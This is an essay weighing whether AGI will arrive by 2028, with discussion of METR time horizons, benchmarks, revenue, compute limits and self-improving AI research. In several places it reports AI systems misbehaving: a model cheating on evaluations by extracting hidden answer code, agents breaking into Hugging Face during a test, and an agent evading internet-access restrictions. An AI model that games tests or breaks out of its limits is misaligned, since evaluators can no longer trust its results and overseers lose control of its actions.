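# Will AGI arrive by 2028? The case that it probably will, and the objection from missing feedback in real tasks

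## What does "AGI by 2028 is more likely than not" claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Cognitive tasks are those that need thought, and perhaps a computer, but no manual work, such as writing software, drafting a contract or working out why sales fell in March. AI systems in 2026 do some of this work better than nearly anyone but still fail at parts that an ordinary office worker finds easy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build many of the most capable systems, are working towards AGI, and their leaders now talk about it arriving in years rather than decades.

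The claim that AGI will more likely than not exist by 2028 comes from remarks like theirs. It has three adjustable parts, which are the definition of AGI, the date, and the level of confidence. A small change in any of them can turn a bold forecast into a fairly safe one, so it helps to fix all three before looking at evidence.

### Which AGI?

The definition of AGI can change a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compare two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. It was 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to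 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Four definitions often come up in arguments about 2028. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), where AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has a much less demanding definition of what it calls "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a short list of tests. The forecasting group AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's human programmers.

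| Definition | Real tasks it includes | Real tasks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours: almost all cognitive tasks | Fixing software, legal drafting, data analysis, and most planning, management and strategy | Manual work; also a few cognitive tasks, because of the word "almost" |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | The whole job of a lawyer, an accountant, a software architect or a chief executive | Mainly physical jobs, such as plumbing |
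| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | Passing for human in a typed conversation, solving commonsense pronoun puzzles, school-level maths, learning one old Atari game | Every actual job |
| Automated coder | Writing, testing and repairing all of an AI company's code | Choosing which research to pursue, and all work outside programming |

A system could meet the Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do a job for a week. An automated coder would be a far bigger event, but it would also fall short of AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects the automated coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. These ranges put the second milestone between about 2028 and 2033, and only the earliest dates in that range support the claim about 2028.

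Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how we interpret "almost". A system that does everything a product manager does except decide what to build would be AGI if such decisions are a tiny part of cognitive work, but not if most professional jobs involve them. The institute's definition removes this ambiguity, since failure in a single office occupation is enough to disqualify a system, but it is so strict that AI could transform the economy without meeting it.

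### By when, and how sure?

People use "by 2028" to mean either by the beginning of 2028 or by its end, which are 13 and 25 months from the start of December 2026. The later deadline is easier to meet, so the version worth testing is that AGI will exist by 31 December 2028.

The choice between the two dates matters. Suppose, unrealistically, that AGI has the same chance p of arriving in every month. A 50% chance over the 25 months to the later date requires 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, so p is about 2.7%. At that rate, the chance of AGI before 1 January 2028 is about 30%. Raising that chance to 50% would require a p of about 5.2%, nearly twice as high.

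"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. This is weaker than "AGI is coming in 2028", because someone at 55% still sees a 45% chance that it won't arrive by then. It is also stronger than "2028 is the most likely year". A forecaster might give 10% to 2027, 20% to 2028, and spread the remaining 70% over later years, with no more than 15% on any one of them. 2028 is the most likely year in that forecast, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is only 30%.

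The 50% threshold also affects what each side has to show. If the case for 2028 needs several things to go right, its probability falls quickly. Three independent conditions at 80% each give 51%, and a fourth lowers that to 41%. Separate routes to AGI raise the probability, since only one has to work. Critics need only a good reason to expect AGI in, say, 2031, and don't have to show that it is impossible or even distant.

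### What the company leaders said

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and recently became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He has given the most specific recent date for AGI. In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expects it within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

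Hassabis's two to three years, counted from October 2026, run from October 2028 to October 2029, and about the first quarter of that window falls in 2028. Read literally, his statement points to AGI in 2029 more than in 2028, and he attached no probability to it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives only the earlier year in its headline but "2028 or 2029" in its text. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports that in a 2025 interview he put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at perhaps 50%.

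Demis Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. At Davos in January 2026, he said it should be able to create a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity and a new genre of art. He also included physical skill, called existing systems "nowhere near", and estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later at Stanford, his estimate was 2030, plus or minus a year. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, quotes the two statements to show that they clash.

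In the nine months since January, the near edge of Hassabis's estimate has moved about two years earlier and the far edge about six. He may have good reasons, since 2026 was an eventful year for AI. But in January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, such as systems that keep learning after training. It is hard to predict the year in which such innovations will arrive. Tom's Guide also reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously.

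Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sounds more confident, but he has a looser definition of AGI in mind. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that he was "70-80% there" and that it was "extremely clear" AGI would come within the next couple of years. The percentage describes how much of the distance he thinks the field has covered, not a probability. His AGI would still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and weak at others, but with a floor of competence under "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". That floor could be well below the level of a skilled professional. By September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was calling AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hasn't worked out that way.

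If AGI is defined loosely enough, "AGI by 2028" is no longer a forecast. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip maker Nvidia, has claimed that AGI is already here. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

In his best-known statement, from the January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic head Dario Amodei wrote that if the exponential trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" until AI is better than humans at essentially everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, including his remark that continuation "is not certain". His claim is therefore conditional, with a vague date and no probability that the trend will continue. In a more precise line from the same essay, which Lockwood excerpts,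 Amodei wrote that AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building its own next generation. That would be a major event, but a system could do it and still be poor at much other office work.

Amodei comes closest to giving a relevant probability in his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI at the level of Nobel laureates across many fields. A summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that he gives this a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. A looser paraphrase by the blog gu-log (2026) adds that he has a hunch the chance is about 50% within one to three years. If the paraphrase is accurate, he thinks the chance reaches 50% around February 2029, just past the deadline, for a target at least as demanding as AGI.

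None of these statements assigns a probability above 50% to full AGI by the end of 2028. Hassabis and Brockman attach strong words to their dates rather than probabilities, and Amodei gives even odds for a slightly later date. 80,000 Hours, which takes short timelines very seriously, gives 40% to a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and warns that the figure can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. "More likely than not by 2028" is a more precise claim than the leaders made, so it needs its own arguments.

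### How the systems learn

Those arguments depend on how AI systems acquire skills. These systems are large language models, networks of billions of adjustable numbers that turn one piece of text into another. Their training has two main stages.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. The network predicts what comes next, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This happens trillions of times. The text always contains the right answer, so feedback (information about how well a task was done that a learner can use to improve) is instant and costs almost nothing. The resulting model has broad knowledge and no particular aim.

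Reinforcement learning (RL) gives it one. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The grader can be a person. Early chatbots became useful when human raters picked the more helpful of several replies and developers trained the models towards those choices. The advances since 2024 owe more to graders that are programs. In the recipe 80,000 Hours describes, developers give the model a maths problem with a known answer, let it write out a chain of reasoning, reinforce the chain if the final answer is correct, and repeat. If the model never gets the answer right, there is no success to reinforce. This is why the recipe didn't seem to work before 2023, when the models' individual reasoning steps were too unreliable.

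An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and a memory for its notes. It makes a plan, takes an action, checks the result, revises the plan and continues until it finishes or gives up. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve its chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), compared with 82% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time.

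Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and that outsiders can't, even after half an hour with Google. GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on it in 2023. The next year, OpenAI's o1, a model trained with RL on reasoning, scored about 70%, roughly level with the experts. But the tasks that are easiest to score are also the ones that suit RL, so high benchmark scores may be weaker evidence of ability at work that nobody knows how to score.

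### A bug and a strategy

Take a shop's website that adds 8% sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. A $50 order should come to $54.00 and comes to $58.32. An engineer has written a test that places such an order and checks the total. A model can now attempt the repair, and a program can run the test and return a verdict within seconds. A developer can start 1,000 copies of the model from the identical broken code, keep the 30 repairs that pass, and train on those before lunch. This is a checkable task: a program can judge the result quickly, cheaply and, for the most part, accurately. (Not perfectly. A lazy repair that prints "$54.00" for every order would pass too, until someone adds a second test.)

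Now suppose a company that sells scheduling software to medical clinics has to choose between building a cheap version for small practices and an expensive one for hospital chains. It picks the hospitals, and a year later revenue is up 12%. It's hard to tell whether that was a good decision, because a competitor went bankrupt in the spring, the new head of sales turned out to be excellent, and nobody will know how the cheap version would have sold. The company also made hundreds of smaller decisions along the way, any of which might explain the increase. It can't go back and try the same year again 1,000 times, and only two such year-long rounds, one after the other, fit before the end of 2028.

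The second case is a messy task, where feedback can be noisy, delayed or absent. Feedback is noisy when the result depends on much besides the quality of the work, as when a café changes its menu in the same week that warm weather arrives, and sales go up. It is delayed when the result arrives long after the choice. A gardener who plants an apple tree in the wrong soil may need years to find out. Feedback is absent when the result never arrives, as when an interviewer turns down a job applicant and never sees how that person would have done. The clinic company has all three problems, because its competitor went bankrupt, it had to wait a year for results, and it can't see how the product it never built would have done.

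Developers can still train models on messy tasks. The company could interview customers next week or count early orders next month, and 80,000 Hours argues that business strategy offers at least some training signal, though collecting it takes more time and computing power. Another model could also grade the plan, since judging a strategy is easier than devising one. Much of the disagreement is about whether these substitutes are good enough.

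The company leaders acknowledge the contrast. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the field has become very good at training models on "tasks that could be measured", starting with maths and programming, and that the quality of a poem is much harder to grade. He expects this to change as AI systems do more of the grading. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei named the need for verification as one reason to doubt the faster dates, though he sees plenty of skill carrying over from work that can be checked to work that can't.

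Both sides therefore accept that AI is progressing rapidly on checkable tasks, but they disagree about whether it will be able to do messy tasks, where feedback is noisy, delayed or absent, by the end of 2028. Those who expect AGI by then think this progress, together with AI's growing help in AI research, will be enough. Their critics think the progress won't carry over to messy tasks in time.

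## Do current trends lead to AGI by 2028?

The most direct argument for AGI by 2028 extrapolates from current trends. AI has improved at a fairly steady rate for years, the causes of that improvement will probably last at least two more, and two more years might be enough to reach AGI. Benjamin Todd made this argument for 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. He thinks the leaders of AI companies are too optimistic, and the earliest date by which he calls AGI more likely than not is 2035. But he also writes that one to five more years of existing trends could be enough, and the early part of that range falls before 2029.

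### Four drivers

Todd attributes recent progress to larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking, and better agents. All four depend on better algorithms and on compute, the calculations that go into training or running a model.

Pretraining compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make its use about three times more efficient each year. Together they give a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective" compute, which compounds to 12⁵, or about 250,000 times, over the five years from 2023 to 2028. Todd puts the increase at 300,000 times, the same as that between GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. He estimates that the final training run for such a model would cost about $6 billion, on a cluster of chips worth about $60 billion, and companies are already building clusters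 of that size. The threefold gain from algorithms is less certain than the growth in compute, because an improvement that helps a small model may do little for one a thousand times larger.

Pretraining has grown more slowly than this lately because developers found better uses for their compute, but scaling it up still improves models. Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above trend on a composite of benchmarks, and the leading explanation is an unusually large pretraining run.

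RL had much more room to grow. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on compute for RL on its R1 model, when larger companies could afford billions. RL also eases the shortage of good text to train on. One model's correct solutions become training data for the next, which can solve harder problems and so supply better data.

By October 2026, however, RL took up most of the compute that companies spend on training. Its share was tiny in 2024, so for two years RL compute could grow much faster than total compute, but it no longer can. AI progress sped up over the same two years. If the one-time shift toward RL caused the speed-up, progress may slow down again even while total compute keeps growing.

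Longer thinking lets a model produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour. Todd estimates that by paying 100,000 times the normal price for longer thinking, someone could get answers that would otherwise be two years away. OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in reaching their claimed solution of a famous mathematical problem. At Todd's conversion rate of 300 tokens a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,800 years to think that much.

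The fourth driver is better agents. Developers keep improving the tools and memory around the model. Now that agents sometimes succeed, developers can also use RL to train them on whole tasks, such as making a purchase. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours, roughly human pace, using only screen images.

Todd expects all four drivers to continue until at least 2028, since companies are on track to at least triple their training compute every year until then. He also expects a new driver by 2030, because one has appeared every year or two so far. If the trends hold, he expects AI systems to beat humans at coding and scientific reasoning and to complete projects of several months on their own. He is less sure that they will handle long, ill-defined work.

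### How METR measures the length of a task

The forecast about months-long projects comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI runs, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

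According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do more than a hundred tasks as quickly as they can. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, but METR uses expert estimates for tasks without reliable times. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.

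METR fits a logistic curve to those results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, P is 50%. For 80% success, (t/h)ᵏ has to equal ¼, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has a k of about 0.85. On that curve it would succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks and 12% of month-long ones.

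The percentages are averages over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's 50% horizon has grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few minutes for GPT-4 and more than 16 hours for the best models of 2026. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. The model's 80% horizon, about three hours, was still short enough to measure reliably. According to Todd, the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

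Cheating has made the time horizons of newer models harder to measure. METR (2026) began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A tester can count such a run as a failure or a success, or discard it, and each choice gives a different horizon. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those runs are discarded. METR concluded that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice.

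In September, METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's first major update since its old tasks became too easy. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that require judgement. So the trend continued past 16 hours, at least for checkable tasks.

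### When would the trend reach a month of work?

If the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours in May 2026, it has to double 5.75 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, which is 54 times longer. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, it has to double 9.33 times. The dates when it reaches these lengths depend on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches a working month | 80% horizon reaches a working year | 80% horizon in December 2028 |
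|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | April 2028 | June 2029 | About 670 hours |
| Seven months | September 2029 | October 2031 | About 67 hours |

If the length of the projects AI can do doubles every four months, AI could do four-month projects by December 2028, but if it doubles every seven months, AI could only do projects of less than two weeks. The length would have to double at least once every 5.4 months to reach a working month by then, and every 3.3 months to reach a working year.

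Some evidence supports a rate that fast. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would reach even a working year in August 2028. But METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

A separate measure also suggests a doubling time of about four months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points on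 this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

Uncertainty about the current horizon matters less than uncertainty about the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate, so the horizon would reach a working month between about November 2027 and September 2028. At the slower rate, it would still miss the deadline.

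*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, with a more worrying result. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some past growth may have been easy because it fell within this shorter range, and all the growth still needed is beyond it. Still, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at over two hours in August 2025 and that of the best models at over 16 hours nine months later, so progress has stayed fast beyond 30 minutes too.

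The trend could slow once RL's catch-up growth ends. If the doubling time went back to seven months in December 2026, the time horizon would reach a working month in about April 2029. If that change came only at the end of 2027, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2028. The trend could also speed up. Todd reports the view that a model able to do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills for year-long ones, in which case the later doublings would come faster.

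### Is a month long enough?

Even if models reach the month-long horizon on time, they may not be AGI. Todd thinks a model that can do METR's month-long tasks may be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer. He thinks one that can do year-long coding tasks could probably do several days or weeks of messier office work, which "wouldn't quite be AGI, but it would be close". If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it reaches a year in June 2029. This fits his overall view that the trends lead to a digital worker able to do most remote jobs in the early 2030s. He thinks this could happen sooner mainly if AI speeds up AI research.

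A month-long task on METR's scale would also take less than a month for someone who already knows the project. The professionals METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Naam cites estimates that an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If so, a month of that expert's work could count as ten months on METR's scale. That would add 3.3 doublings and move the date from April 2028 to about May 2029.

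Naam's main objection is that AI performs far worse on the tasks that AI companies actually give it. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month would take 9.3 doublings. Even if each doubling took four months, agents would not reach a working month until late 2029.

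The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses, with three and six hours as the midpoints, puts the 50% horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as they improved. Still, on this evidence OpenAI's agents are improving faster at long tasks than at doing short ones reliably, and an AI that replaces skilled workers would need to be reliable.

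### The results in mathematics

AI can progress quickly when a program or an expert can check its answers, as it has in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems, the hardest of which would normally need a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached the level predicted for 2030 in September 2026.

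Epoch AI had also released Tier 4, an even harder set of problems meant to stay beyond AI's reach. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, missing one.

The next tests used problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI collected 50 of them for FrontierMath: Open Problems and had programs built to check proposed solutions. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed six as solved by AI. That month, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 open problems, including a million-dollar prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In October, it published 722 manuscripts from the same model.

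Some of these results are better supported than others. The six solutions on Epoch AI's list passed checks designed in advance. Many of the 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. That rules out nearly all errors of logic, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. In November the blogger thezvi mentioned, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an unconfirmed claim that someone had used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support Todd's statement that AI has solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, although solving even a fraction of them would be extraordinary.

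These results are strong evidence that AI can reach and pass expert level on checkable tasks within a year or two, and that forecasters have underestimated the speed of this progress, but they are much weaker evidence about other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have focused their RL. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test with a set-up that companies haven't focused on, though it had little earlier data for comparison. Todd himself expects the next wave of solved problems to be in theoretical physics, computer science and chemical modelling, where much of the work is also virtual and checkable.

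### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Revenue is a broader test than any benchmark, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them whether or not anyone can score its work. According to Todd, the leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year by autumn 2026, and their revenue had more than tripled each year for over four years. If it keeps tripling every year, it will reach $10 trillion in about four years. Todd thinks a system that earns this much would probably be close to AGI, in the sense that it could do most remote work.

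This extrapolation doesn't reach its target by 2028. Revenue growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. But even at 5.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase from September 2026 would take 2.7 years (ln 100 / ln 5.5), until mid-2029. Annual revenue at the end of 2028 would be about $4.6 trillion at that rate, or $1.2 trillion if it only triples each year.

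The $10 trillion threshold is also a guess, as Todd acknowledges in a footnote. He chose it because $100 trillion is nearly the output of the world economy and $1 trillion seems too low. White-collar workers earn about 25% of world output, so $10 trillion would be a bit less than half their pay. AI revenue could reach that level without AGI, or fall short of it even with AGI, since competition might push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces.

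Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predict in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the most advanced AI pays off best, such as software, chip design, finance and law, rather than the whole economy. If they are right, revenue could grow tenfold from today while AI remains useless for many ordinary jobs. The argument from revenue would be stronger at $10 trillion a year, because it is hard to see how a few specialised fields could pay that much. But the revenue that is plausible by 2028 is low enough that concentration in a few fields would still be a good explanation for it.

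### What could break the trends before 2029?

Chips will probably be the tightest physical limit, but mostly after 2028. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced factories for phone chips, so AI chip production could grow by taking over that capacity. Todd says AI chips already take up about half of it. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), compared with at least a tripling each year now. Todd estimates that progress that now takes two years would then take three to five.

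At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, which is manageable, but a further tenfold increase would raise that to 40%. Money isn't a serious limit yet either, since $100 billion in revenue easily covers a $10 billion training run. Another hundredfold increase in compute after 2028 would cost trillions. Investors would pay for it only if revenue kept growing, so a recession or a disappointing year could stop the build-up early. A war over Taiwan could stop it immediately, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

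For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential data about Anthropic's unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this finding, because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

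The companies could also choose to slow down, and in 2026 they briefly did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of its RL training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier RL exercises for several weeks.

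None of this lasted long. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, and METR judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches one working month in April 2028, about eight months before the deadline. Several pauses of a few weeks would not delay it past the deadline, but a year-long industry-wide halt would push the date to 2029.

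## Could AI research that automates itself bring AGI sooner?

Todd thinks current trends lead to AGI in the early 2030s, so the case for 2028 depends on something speeding them up, and the main candidate is AI that does AI research. Much of this research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, the kinds of work that AI learns fastest. A company could therefore train its models to do AI research first, then have them work out how to train a model to be a good lawyer or product manager. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody knows how to do that yet.

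Many researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research again.

### From coder to researcher to AGI

The best-known version of the argument is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticised it in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, and a reader's reply to the post describes the scenario's steps.

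The loop starts with the automated coder. People still decide which experiments to run, so research becomes only about five times faster. The next milestone is an automated researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing experiments, making sense of messy data and inventing methods. The scenario assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from the first milestone to the second, or about one year at five times the speed. A fifth of the company's compute could then run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed. That would make research about 25 times faster, and the AI researchers would then build systems far more capable than people.

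The timing depends heavily on that first multiplier. The reader who wrote the reply thinks a rapid take-off is likely, but expects the automated coder to make research three times faster rather than five, so the five years of work would take 20 months instead of 12. If the automated coder arrived at the end of 2027, the automated researcher would then follow in August 2029 rather than December 2028. Both dates would be somewhat earlier if research kept speeding up along the way, but AGI would still be a further step beyond the automated researcher.

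### When does the loop speed up?

Better AI allows more research, but researchers find the easiest ideas first, so further progress gets harder. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete.

Suppose a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and progress speeds up. If that pattern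 continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but in reality the software would hit some physical limit first.

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Even with no new chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

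Forethought guesses that software efficiency might double every month or two once AI has automated AI research, compared with about every six months in 2025. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time for each new doubling | Time for five doublings, a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months |
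| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months |

Progress can be fast at first even if the feedback loop gradually weakens. At r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Forethought considers roughly similar to AI's improvement from all sources, including new chips, in 2025.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast the effort that went into it grew. Forethought collected estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that RL needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These figures leave out some improvements, such as entirely new abilities, so Forethought's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past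 researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, which may explain some of their progress. At the low end of this final range, the loop would fade quickly, and at the high end it would explode.

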